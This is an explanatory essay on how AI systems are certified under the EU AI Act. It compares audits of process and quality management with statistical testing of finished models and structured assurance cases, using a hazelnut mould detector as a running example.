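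The strict condition on access to the model is a smaller obstacle than it might appear, because an assessor can measure how often the system flags the wrong person without seeing its weights. The assessor only needs to submit photographs to a working system and compare its answers with the correct ones. The weights would matter more for finding a hidden weakness, such as a trigger that an attacker planted during training.

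Process evidence alone can be enough to refuse a certificate. If the training data fail the Act's requirements, the notified body must refuse certification, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII contains no exception for a system that performs well despite its data. Under EASA's proposals, too, a good test result can't make up for data that do not comply.

### AI inside regulated products

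A medical device or a lift already goes through a conformity assessment under its own law, and the Act adds its requirements to that procedure. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 43 gave notified bodies Annex VII's powers over data, tests and models in these cases, but did not require them to assess the AI quality management system.

Jacobs and colleagues reviewed the product laws and found that many use procedures that involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management. In one common combination, a notified body examines the design of a product type, and the manufacturer then takes responsibility for making every copy match it. This may suit a mechanical part, but Jacobs and colleagues consider the examination inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, because so much depends on how the manufacturer deals with later surprises.

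The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added an assessment of quality management but dropped the powers over data, tests and models. Under product laws that allow a procedure based on quality assurance alone, a notified body could then have approved the manufacturer's organisation without any duty to assess the AI system itself. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this only replaced one gap with the opposite one, and argued that an assessment should have to cover both the quality management system and the AI system. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 does this by requiring an assessment of the quality management system, with later surveillance, and keeping the powers over data, tests and models.

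The Act still leaves gaps in third-party assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid this assessment by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers can still do this when the product has an AI component, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even when the medical device rules place them in a high-risk class, so the AI in them does not count as high-risk under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software for diagnostic decisions that could cause a death.

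The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from this part of the Act and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation was already excluded, but its rule-makers must take the Act's requirements into account, so EASA has been drafting its own requirements.

### Harmonised standards and the delay

The Act relies on harmonised standards to give providers and notified bodies an agreed way to decide what "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" mean in practice. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and cites the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. This is known as a presumption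 of conformity. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them has to justify its own solution and, for a biometric system, loses the option of internal control.

The standards could in principle supply the statistical rules that the Act lacks, but the first draft to reach public consultation, prEN 18286, covers quality management instead. According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the international law firm CMS, the draft appeared on 30 October 2025 and translates Article 17 into controls that companies can implement and auditors can check. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, these controls require top management to take responsibility for a quality policy and a compliance strategy, and the company to have procedures for risk management, data governance, verification, validation and changes to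 the system.

Work on data has come closer to the statistical questions. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) outlined two drafts as convenor of the group responsible for them. The draft on data quality covered a dataset's life from planning and collection through labelling and release to retirement, and it singled out the "semantic independence of testing data". Such a rule could help when test cases differ from the training cases in form but not in substance, as with twenty photographs of the same nut. The draft on bias had a section on how to measure it, which Davenport marked "help welcomed". The group also needed more people who knew about dataset governance.

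CEN and CENELEC have planned a separate standard for accuracy and robustness. It is unlikely to contain a single pass mark, because it has to cover face recognition, exam marking and credit scoring. It could still specify how providers should choose a metric, draw a sample and report the uncertainty, which would give a notified body a firmer basis for rejecting a poor test.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, citing delays to the standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They also told the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with both the Act and the law covering its product. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

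The postponement also enlarges the group of systems that may never undergo an assessment. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. For example, if the maker of the job program sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged program for years without assessing it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

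### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify a system

Before then, a company that wants something to show its customers can obtain a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. The auditor may look at particular systems as examples, but judges the organisation. The certificate also creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards cited for that purpose can create one.

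Accreditation bodies use EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 to assess certifiers of management systems, and EN ISO/IEC 17065 to assess certifiers of products, services and processes. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditation to EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not establish that a body can assess technical systems. For assessments under Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065 because it considers examining technical documentation part of product certification. Where a product law leads it to prefer EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, it adds requirements for knowledge of the product.

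The Digital Omnibus specifies the necessary competence in more detail by introducing codes that define which systems a notified body may assess, with separate codes for uses and for technologies. To assess the stadium's system, a notified body would presumably need both the code for remote biometric identification and the code for image and video processing. An auditor who knows management systems but has never evaluated a face recognition system should not qualify.

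Kuch and Kirmes, who had called certified management systems the only available trust anchor for complex models, also co-wrote the later article by Jacobs and colleagues. That article still puts great weight on the organisation, but its criticism of the Commission's proposal shows that auditing the organisation is not enough either. It argues for auditing quality management because a one-time inspection has limits. This is a good reason to keep monitoring the provider after the certificate is issued, but it does not establish that companies with well-run management systems build more accurate models.

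## The case for testing the finished system

A certifier can measure how accurate a model is, and Nessler and colleagues want the law to require that measurement. In a 2023 position paper, written while the AI Act was still a draft, they called a reliable assessment of a system's statistical properties the "indispensable, mandatory nucleus" of conformity assessment. They objected that the draft required "a huge volume of documentation" but set no testable level of quality, so its certificates would create false trust.

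### From unpredictable training to random samples

The argument begins with how unpredictable training is. A slight change in the settings can produce a very different model, so studying the process does not reveal which inputs the finished model will get wrong. Nessler and colleagues allow exceptions for very simple models and for formally stated properties, which people can sometimes prove even for a large network. For example, a proof might establish that slightly brighter light never changes the label of a given photograph. But nobody can formally define what mould looks like, so nobody can prove that the hazelnut factory's detector recognises it.

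A certifier who cannot derive a model's behaviour has to observe it, but can test only a tiny share of the inputs the model will receive, so any claim about the rest must be statistical. Testers draw independent random samples from the intended domain, run the model on them and count how often they are satisfied with the result. If nothing about those samples has influenced training, users can expect about the same success rate on average. The same reasoning applies to fairness, the appropriateness of a chatbot's answers and anything else testers can measure.

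Nessler and colleagues imagine a knife for cutting vegetables, whose makers trained it on apples, green broccoli and ripe watermelons, among other things. It won't cut Belle de Boskoop apples, squashes crooked cucumbers and has trouble with unripe melons. Outside the kitchen it fails most of the time. "Cutting vegetables" describes the knife's intended purpose, but not precisely enough for anyone to estimate how often it fails. Testers could instead visit random private households in Europe and estimate the probability that the knife fails to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal. The result would probably differ for restaurant kitchens or for homes in China, so a failure rate means little unless its domain is stated.

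They also compare the test with the randomised trials that measure whether a medicine works. A chemist may know exactly how a drug is manufactured, and have a good theory of what it does in the body, without knowing how many patients it will help. The comparison is apt to that extent, but randomisation serves a different purpose in each case. A drug trial assigns patients at random to the medicine or an alternative, so that the groups differ only by chance, and the patients are usually volunteers from a limited number of hospitals. A test of a model needs the cases themselves to be selected at random. If the factory took test photographs only from orchards that volunteered, the result might not hold for the others. Drug regulators also inspect factories, so they don't rely on trials alone.

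Researchers outside this group accept the central step. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe machine learning as an empirical science in which there is no theoretical way to know how well a particular model will do on a task. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that no mathematical models of these systems are good enough to verify their safety, which leaves testing. It also expresses doubts about testing, because nobody has meaningful criteria for how much of a model's behaviour the tests have covered. One response is to test scenarios that target specific properties. For example, the factory could deliberately photograph grey mould on dark nuts. This might expose a weakness that a random sample would miss, but it would not measure how often the detector fails on the belt.

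*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test cases must include all important inputs in proportion to how often they occur, because a classifier should be judged by how often it errs. One mistake, such as labelling a picture of a panda as a gibbon, does not make it defective, since people can apparently always find some counterexample, and one error in 10,000 cases may be acceptable. Established techniques for reducing the number of tests do not account for how often inputs occur. Combinatorial testing, for example, only aims to cover combinations of conditions with as few cases as possible.

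### The three elements of functional trustworthiness

Nessler and colleagues call this kind of quality functional trustworthiness. Judging it requires a definition of the application domain that allows random sampling, minimum performance requirements that reflect the acceptable risk, and a statistically valid test of those requirements on independent samples.

The domain definition has to fix a reference distribution, the probabilities with which testers draw inputs. The position paper calls this the "technical distribution". Nobody can list every photograph that a factory camera might take, with its probability, so the definition describes in words how to obtain one random sample at a time. A definition for photographs of hazelnuts could start by giving every nut that passes camera 2 between September and March the same chance of selection, because "photographs of hazelnuts" alone would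 be too vague. For a medical system, the definition might include the specification of the X-ray machine, the instructions for positioning patients, and the patients' ethnicity. Independent people who know the field should all understand the definition in the same way. The group later developed this idea into the Stochastic Application Domain Definition, or SADD.

The minimum performance requirements consist of metrics and the values the system must reach. They must cover every risk of the application, including discrimination, as well as what an average user can fairly expect, such as a robotaxi driving towards the passenger's destination. An overall error rate is rarely enough, because an error rate of one in 10,000 could mean that the detector misses every mouldy nut of one rare variety. Some qualities cannot be expressed as a number. Schweighofer and colleagues, for example, assess qualitatively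 how well a user can control the system.

Once the domain and the requirements are fixed, testers draw samples from the domain, measure the model's performance on them and calculate how confident they can be that it meets the requirements. Nessler and colleagues admit that this may take a very large number of samples, and that in many applications this is unavoidable. They allow testers to reduce the number by using synthetic samples or extra samples from critical regions, for instance, if a precise mathematical argument supports it in the individual case. For example, if one nut in 1,000 is mouldy, a random sample of 10,000 nuts contains only about ten mouldy ones. The testers could deliberately draw many more mouldy nuts and adjust the calculation to match the proportions on the belt.

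*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) proposes a similar procedure. Evaluators agree on numerical limits with stakeholders, then draw a representative sample with help from experts in the field. They estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the result on many random resamples of the test data. They then compute an index that compares performance with the limits. The main difference is where the limits come from. Stakeholders might agree on a figure because competitors achieve it, whereas a risk analysis has to start from the harm that errors would cause.

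### Failure rates become targets

In classical risk management, according to Nessler and colleagues, engineers treat the likelihood of a failure as a given. They estimate it, consider how bad the consequences would be, and decide whether they need further protection. With a learned model, developers can change the likelihood of failure by collecting more data or training again, or they can give up on the model. The risk analysis should therefore set the highest acceptable failure rate, which becomes the minimum performance requirement.

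Suppose one hazelnut in 1,000 is mouldy, a jar contains 100 nuts, and the factory decides that at most one jar in 1,000 may contain a mouldy nut. Without sorting, nearly one jar in ten would contain one. The detector has to make such jars about 100 times rarer, so it may miss at most about 1 per cent of mouldy nuts. If a new supplier's nuts are mouldy twice as often, that limit falls to about half a per cent, even though the factory's standard for jars is the same. The factory also needs a limit on how many sound nuts the detector rejects, because a detector that rejected every nut would meet the first limit.

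Developers can easily set the requirement on the wrong quantity. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that is 95 per cent accurate per image. Inspecting one large item can take 30 images, in which case the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. To keep errors to 5 per cent of items, the system would need to be about 99.8 per cent accurate per image. These calculations assume that errors on different images of an item are independent. If errors cluster on a few difficult items, fewer items will be affected.

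Aviation regulators already set a target for catastrophic failures, so setting one for learned models is less of a departure from engineering practice than Nessler and colleagues suggest. The larger change is that testers would have to measure the model against its target, which DO-178C does not require for software.

The risk analysis also depends on how much harm is acceptable, which testing cannot settle. Schweighofer and colleagues would set the strictness of the statistical test by the residual risk that the developers "are willing to bear", but in the hazelnut case the customers would bear much of that risk. Even if a certifier established that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of mouldy nuts, that result would not show whether one mouldy jar in 1,000 is tolerable.

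### Whether a fixed test set can serve certification

Nessler and colleagues argue against testing every product for an application on the same carefully assembled test set, although this would make certification cheaper. They call the idea a fallacy and trace it to the benchmark datasets of academic research. Researchers have good reason to use fixed public datasets, which let them compare training methods under equal conditions. A certificate, however, concerns how one particular model will perform in the real world. Because it is also worth money, developers have an incentive to learn what the test contains, and nobody could ever rule out that some of this information had reached the training process.

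Fixed datasets can also contain clues that do not exist outside them. Winter and colleagues describe an online competition to classify marine animals by their sounds, in which one team achieved almost 100 per cent accuracy using only the lengths, time stamps and order of the audio files. These clues came from how the organisers had assembled the dataset, so such a model would be useless at sea. Any later user of the dataset could have exploited the same clues.

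The objection is convincing for public test sets. It also applies to a secret set if the certifier uses it repeatedly and reports the results in detail. If the certifier tells the factory which 30 of 1,000 nuts its detector mislabelled, the developers can add similar nuts to the training data. The detector will then probably do better on the next test than on the belt.

The objection is weaker if the certifier draws the set at random, keeps it secret and uses it only once. Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the samples after training, which is a simple precaution against leaks. But samples from a week earlier would be just as valid if nobody involved in training had access to them and the nuts on the belt had not changed since. The group has also been more flexible in practice. All three position paper authors co-wrote the audit catalogue that Winter and colleagues published in 2021.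 The catalogue accepted a test set that developers had split off from their data and left unused until the end. It added a field test on entirely new data only for systems that could do limited harm.

### Whether rules on training data can secure fairness

Nessler and colleagues also reject the idea that a model will be fair if its training data are representative of the application domain. Even in a perfectly representative dataset, some examples influence the result more than others. Support vector machines, an older type of model, change the weight of examples during training by design. In deep learning, what the model learns depends mostly on complicated correlations among examples, which nobody can balance by counting people in each group.

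Developers may also have good reasons to use training data whose proportions differ from those in the domain. Suppose that 2 per cent of applicants have foreign degrees, both in reality and in the training data, and that the program that sorts job applications wrongly rejects too many of them. The developers might correct this by adding many more applications with foreign degrees to the training data. A strict rule that the training data must match the domain would forbid this. Nessler and colleagues conclude that any regulation restricting the design of the training set is "at best futile and at worst counterproductive", and that only tests of the trained model can establish whether it discriminates.

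Representative data do not guarantee fairness, but checking the training data can still be useful because the test data may have the same faults. Suppose recruiters who undervalued foreign degrees labelled past applications as "suitable" or "unsuitable". Stadelmann and colleagues point out that biased judgements in the training data will also be present in the model. If the same recruiters label the test applications, a program that has copied their prejudice will score well. Choosing the test applications at random would not correct their labels. An auditor might discover the problem by asking who labelled the data.

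The position paper is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 catalogue by Winter and colleagues, which makes representative training data a condition of certification. This condition restricts how anyone who wants the certificate can design their training set, much as a law would.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the Act's rule on training data. It argues that by requiring only "sufficiently representative" datasets, the Act may weaken providers' duty to deal with groups that the data represent badly. Testing the trained model against a separate error limit for each group would partly answer both criticisms, because developers would be free to choose their training data but accountable for the result.

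### What the adopted Act did with the criticism

The adopted Act only partly addresses the criticism of its draft. Article 9, which covers risk management, requires providers to set thresholds before testing, and these are close to minimum performance requirements. But the Act does not explicitly require providers to derive these thresholds from the risk analysis.

Nessler and colleagues argued that calling a test set "sufficiently representative" is meaningless unless it is a random sample from a well-defined distribution. The adopted Article 10 uses the phrase but still does not mention random sampling. In 2025 Schweighofer and colleagues noted that representativeness did not yet have an exact definition for the complex data used in machine learning. They proposed that testers draw independent random samples according to a written domain definition. A harmonised standard could adopt this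 interpretation without any change to the Act.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds some support for careful testing in the current Act, because Article 15(2) calls for work on benchmarks and measurement methods. If "benchmark" comes to mean a fixed public dataset, certifiers will have to deal with leaked test data. They could avoid this if the benchmark instead prescribed how to draw fresh samples.

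The rules on training data remain, and Recital 67, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for specific attention to biases. But its requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, so the developers who added foreign degrees to correct a bias would have a reasonable defence. The Act still uses "intended purpose" as the measure of what is appropriate, though Nessler and colleagues wanted a more exact term.

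### What random testing cannot measure

Nessler and colleagues concede that random testing does not measure how well a system withstands deliberate attacks. A banned football supporter could try different patterns of face paint until the stadium's camera no longer recognised him. A random sample of spectators would almost certainly include nobody wearing that pattern, so the measured error rate would not reflect this weakness. Providers need other defences, such as preventing attackers from experimenting on the model. Chatbots are unusually vulnerable to such attacks because users can keep rewording a request until they get the answer they want.

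Inputs from outside the domain are another difficulty. If the factory starts buying almonds, the detector's error rate on hazelnuts doesn't show how well it will work on almonds. Testers can try some unfamiliar inputs, but designing valid statistical measures for them is often very hard and sometimes impossible. The position paper describes differences between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use as an unsolved problem for certification. A common case is a model that learned from simulations, which usually differ at least slightly from reality, so the final test has to rely on real data.

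It is also impossible to test a system in advance if it keeps optimising itself, because the function that will eventually make the decisions does not exist yet. The procedure is meant mainly for "locked" models, which do not change after assessment.

### How much weight "exclusively" can bear

The position paper's executive summary states that a trustworthy, professional AI system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its domain is defined and in having been tested statistically on that domain. Read literally, this would count a system that failed the test as trustworthy, which can't be the intended meaning. It would also make security irrelevant, although the paper acknowledges that random tests do not cover deliberate attacks. The test is also only as good as the evidence that nobody used the test samples in training, which has to come from records of the development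 process.

Later in the same summary, Nessler and colleagues make the more moderate claim that trustworthiness lies "first and foremost" in correct testing and a precise domain, and they describe human oversight, logging and protection against attacks as important but secondary. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* (November 2023) uses "primarily" in place of "first and foremost". In TÜV AUSTRIA's podcast announcement *Ein Viertel KI* (2026), the head of the company's AI subsidiary accepts that governance and compliance matter but says that real assurance requires measurable safety.

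The weaker claim, that testing changes how much a certifier can justifiably say about a system, is much easier to defend. A test does not improve the model, so two identical mould detectors will miss the same nuts even if only one has been tested in a laboratory. But a certifier needs a valid test to say how many mouldy nuts will get through, however flawless the development records are. With such a test, the certifier can say this even if the developers were careless and lucky. The test result is little help, though, to a buyer who may also want to know whether such developers would notice a fault next season.

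### The company that sells the certificate

TÜV AUSTRIA has a commercial interest in this argument. When the position paper appeared, its co-author Thomas Doms ran the company's AI services. Nessler and colleagues described the TÜV AUSTRIA certificate as the only one on the market that covered both the final product's quality and its development. In its own paper a few weeks later, TÜV AUSTRIA rejected "purely paper- and document-based reviews" of risky systems and recommended its own procedure as a basis for regulation. It also stated that thorough audits had always stayed within an economically justifiable scope, but gave no costs.

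The company now offers the scheme through TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture with its research partners. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a TRUSTIFAI press release from September, says that companies can get certified by TÜV AUSTRIA without waiting for the European standards, and that experts connected with TRUSTIFAI sit on the committees writing those standards. Another TRUSTIFAI release, pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box* (3 December 2026), says the scheme also covers systems based on generative models.

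The commercial interest is a reason for outsiders to examine how TÜV AUSTRIA applies the argument, but it does not make the argument wrong, and researchers with no evident stake in the certificate accept its main premise. Outside examination has been difficult. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reports that the catalogue behind the 2021 white paper is not public, so other auditors cannot use it. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the approach is not part of an accredited scheme and does not replace assessment by a notified body under the AI Act.

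The certificate also covers far more than a domain definition and a test. TÜV AUSTRIA's product page lists 56 categories of checks, of which 21 concern software security, 14 data protection and 9 ethics. Only 12 fall under functional requirements for AI, and these include documentation and communication. The number of categories does not show how much weight each one carries, but the auditors do spend part of their time on process evidence. Winter and colleagues thought that auditors often achieve more by confirming that a process exists than by verifying that it is correct.

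## The case for a combined safety argument

Suppose the hazelnut factory's detector may miss at most 1 per cent of mouldy nuts, and in a laboratory test it misses four out of 1,000. A detector whose true miss rate was 1 per cent would do this well only about three times in a hundred. The result can therefore be strong evidence that the detector meets the limit, but whether it is depends on facts that the test figure doesn't show.

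The nuts must be a fair sample of those that reach the belt. Only one nut in 1,000 is mouldy, so the laboratory would have to sort through about a million to find its 1,000 mouldy ones, and might be tempted to grow mould on sound nuts in a warm cupboard instead. The labels must be right too. If the inspectors overlook grey mould on dark nuts, nobody will count those nuts as misses. The factory must also run the same model that the laboratory tested. If an engineer later compresses it for a cheaper processor, the four misses will have come from testing a different program. A certifier learns about this from process evidence, such as the sampling log, the labelling procedure and the release record.

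The development records could be flawless even if the detector had missed 400 nuts. Some engineers conclude that a certifier should judge an argument that combines the records with the test results, because neither is enough to justify certification on its own.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case if the claim is about safety. The author divides the main claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and keeps dividing until a document or measurement can support each one. Listing what would defeat each claim also helps reviewers know what to look for.

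For the factory, the main claim could be that at most one jar in 1,000 from line 2 will contain a mouldy nut.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A detector that misses at most 1 per cent of mouldy nuts is good enough | Risk analysis; counts of mouldy nuts in each supplier's deliveries | A new supplier's nuts are mouldy twice as often |
| The test nuts are a random sample of the mouldy nuts on the line | Sampling plan and log | The laboratory grew the mould itself |
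| No information about the test nuts reached the developers | Access records | A developer photographed the same delivery for training |
| The labels are right | Separate labels from two inspectors; laboratory cultures for doubtful nuts | Both inspectors overlook grey mould on dark nuts |
| The detector misses at most 1 per cent of such nuts | Test report with four misses in 1,000 | The 1,000 photographs show only 200 different nuts |
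| The line runs the tested model with the tested camera settings | Release record; digital fingerprint of the model file | An engineer compressed the model after the test |
| The air jet removes the nuts that the detector labels mouldy | Trial runs on the line | Nuts pass in pairs and the jet hits the wrong one |

Only the test report and the trial runs measure what the finished system does. Without them, the case would contain no evidence about whether mouldy nuts leave the belt. But the main claim depends on every row of the table. A very low miss rate can't make up for a doubtful sampling log, because the log is the reason to believe the miss rate applies to the factory's nuts. The table doesn't give an overall probability that the main claim is true, and combining the doubts numerically is a separate problem.

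### AMLAS builds the argument during development

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for writing such a case while developers build the learned component. At the end of each of its six stages, the developers fill in an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with gaps for the details of their system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence.

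In the first stage, engineers work out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. A car's detector might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The engineers then translate this into a checkable requirement for the model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, every box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. This covers only the boxes that are drawn, so a detector could meet it and still miss a child completely. The engineers would need another requirement for missed pedestrians. A reviewer who compares the box requirement with the original safety requirement has a good chance of noticing this gap, which no test against the box requirement would reveal.

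In the third stage, the team collects data for training, for comparing candidate models and for verification. The verification set stays hidden from the developers. The team must check that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For a system that recognises 43 road signs, Hawkins and colleagues combine each sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 cases. If the team checks the data systematically against these cases, it might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team does not have to fill every gap, but it must explain why the remaining gaps do not undermine the system's safety.

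Next, the developers train the model and log their reasons for choosing its type and settings. In the verification stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both. The argument pattern supports the claim that the model meets a requirement with two kinds of evidence: the verification results and a log, which must show that the verifiers worked independently and kept their data from the developers. The method therefore requires records to back up the test results. In the last stage, engineers install the model in the wider system and test the two together.

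Under AMLAS, the verification team collects data "with the aim of testing the models to breaking point", so it favours hard cases, such as an icy, foggy road with a vehicle approaching on the wrong side. A model may fail much more often on these cases than on ordinary journeys, so even a good verification result does not show how often the model will fail in use, which is what Nessler and colleagues want to know.

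Hawkins and colleagues also leave parts of the argument to others. They explicitly assume that engineers have correctly defined the component's safety requirements, and expect the safety case for the whole system to support this assumption. Their pattern includes a claim that the test platform sufficiently resembles the one in the finished product, but they do not develop that claim. A certifier would have to ask for support for both the assumption and the claim.

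### UL 4600 assesses the argument itself

UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the 281-page standard appeared on 1 April 2020, and stresses that the standard "is not a test". Phil Koopman, an engineer at the safety company Edge Case Research, said, "We're not standardizing the product." The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

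Developers who follow the standard write a safety case, and assessors check whether it covers what it should. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard prescribes no technology, sets no acceptable level of risk and has no pass or fail criteria for safety. Two companies could therefore both conform while accepting very different crash rates. The standard's scope, as reproduced in the GlobalSpec catalogue, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Design teams must add whatever else matters for their product.

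According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts from the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case, and another assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The resulting report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but does not disclose the contents of the case. The developer need not reveal any technical information to the public. A city deciding whether to admit a fleet of driverless taxis could learn from such a report that the company has an orderly argument, but would have to ask the company for the evidence.

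### Fraunhofer's catalogue relies mainly on documents

An audit catalogue gives developers and assessors a list of topics to work through, so they don't have to construct an argument from scratch. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents the Fraunhofer catalogue, which first appeared in German in 2021 and covers six dimensions.

| Dimension | What the assessor considers |
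|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the system puts people at an unjustified disadvantage |
| Autonomy and control | How people and the system divide the work, and whether users know enough to intervene |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand the results, and auditors can trace them |
| Reliability | Performance on normal, disturbed and unsuitable inputs, and estimates of uncertainty |
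| Safety and security | Injuries or damage from a malfunction, and tampering by attackers |
| Data protection | Exposure of personal data or business secrets |

The assessment begins with how much harm a failure in each dimension could cause. The factory could rate the potential harm as low for fairness and skip that dimension, because its detector neither processes personal data nor judges people. Nobody may give reliability a low rating. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if a malfunction would do no harm at all, a program that produced random answers would work just as well.

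For every dimension rated medium or high, the developers analyse the risks, set objectives and choose criteria for meeting them. They then list the measures they have taken for the data, the learned component, the software around it and the system's operation. The evidence for a measure may be a description of a design decision, a test report, a planned procedure or a combination. From this material they build what the catalogue calls a "safeguarding argumentation", first for each risk, then for each dimension and finally for the whole system.

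The catalogue sets no general pass mark because it has to suit very different systems. It gives the example of machine translation, where the BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. It cites a recommendation of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Developers have to justify a pass mark for their own application.

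The assessor considers trade-offs last. Publishing more about how a system works may help attackers, for example, and some definitions of fairness conflict with high accuracy. The assessor may accept a remaining gap if it is within reasonable limits and the developers can plausibly show that such a conflict makes it unavoidable.

Poretschkin and colleagues call their approach "primarily product-oriented", and the assessor does examine one application rather than the company's management. But much of the evidence consists of the developers' own documents. In the standard procedure, an expert judges whether these are plausible, complete and appropriate. Independent testing by the assessor gives a higher level of assurance but is optional, so a system could pass without any outsider having run it. If the system is not yet in operation, the assessor mainly considers whether the planned monitoring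 would be sufficient, since nobody can yet observe whether the company carries it out.

Because the catalogue relies on documents, it is also hard to apply to a system whose developers no longer work on it, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* found with the emotion recogniser.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's 2025 catalogue and what its auditors find

The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue makes measurement more central. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the 2025 version, which has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The software pillar covers basics such as developer training, testing and safe updates. Systems with relevant risks also need a separate security certificate. The ethics and data privacy pillar also covers whether anyone should build the system at all.

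The functional pillar has thirteen sections, which follow a system from the first idea to its use. For each section, the white paper lists mistakes that auditors have typically found.

| Section | Examples of what auditors found |
|---|---|
| Use case | An unrealistic goal, or a task that a simple rule could handle |
| Quality and risk | No thought for malicious users or for the effects of wrong predictions |
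| Application domain | Training and test data only from German-speaking countries for a system meant for all of Europe |
| Data collection | Image filters used as a substitute for pictures taken in the real conditions |
| Data analysis | Many duplicates |
| Data preparation | Pictures from one video in both the training and the test data |
| Model development | An unsuitable metric, or too few test cases for a firm conclusion |
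| Quantitative inspection | No statistical test, or one with wrong assumptions |
| Qualitative inspection | Attention only to cases where the model does well |
| Explainability | Explanation tools misused to show users how far to trust a prediction |
| Operation | No detection of changes in the inputs |
| Failure handling | No record of when the system switched to its fallback |
| Communication | No history of changes to the documentation |

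Several of these mistakes would make a bad system look good in a test. If a team darkens daytime photographs with a filter and calls them night scenes, it can measure the system's error rate on them correctly and still know little about how well it works at night. An auditor is more likely to find the fault by asking where the pictures came from than by repeating the calculation. Missing fallback records, by contrast, would not affect the test result but would make later failures harder to trace.

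The list shows that auditors found such faults in real systems, but Schweighofer and colleagues don't report how often each one occurred. The company also has an interest in showing that its audits find problems. The list is still useful to a certifier who needs to know where a test report may be misleading.

The auditors also require tests beyond the random sample. The company must define situations the system is not designed for, collect examples of each and measure how reliably the system detects them. The factory might have to photograph almonds, stones and bits of shell, and check how often the detector flags them as unfamiliar. The company must also attack its own model with up-to-date methods. These requirements address two weaknesses of random testing that Nessler and colleagues conceded in 2023, but testers can still try only the attacks and unfamiliar objects that somebody thinks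 of.

### The "illusion" of relying on performance tests alone

The 2025 white paper concludes that it is "an illusion to assume that performance tests alone are sufficient" to judge an AI system conclusively. Three of its fourteen authors, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, wrote the 2023 position paper. In 2023 they had used the word "illusion" against their opponents, warning that the draft AI Act would create a "false illusion of trust" in systems that nobody had assessed adequately.

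The later sentence mostly restates the position of Nessler and colleagues, who already held that leaked information makes a test worthless and that the rest of the system needs checking too. The 2025 paper still places the statistical assessment "at the heart" of the audit.

It does contradict the position paper's stronger claim, which uses the word "exclusively". The emphasis has also changed since 2023, when other inspection methods were secondary. In 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues wrote that auditors must investigate all design choices and implementation details to establish that the tests are valid, and that overall trust requires proper quality management, for example under ISO/IEC 42001. They still treat measurement as central, but combine it with evidence from the development process.

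### Persuasive arguments with weak evidence

The main objection to assurance cases is that a persuasive argument can hide weak evidence. Suppose the factory claims that no information about the test nuts reached the developers, and its evidence is a company policy that forbids such access. The policy exists and is correctly referenced, so an assessor who checks only for completeness and traceability would accept the row. But the policy doesn't show whether anybody opened the folder. In a case with hundreds of claims, a tidy diagram could make many claims with similarly weak evidence look well supported.

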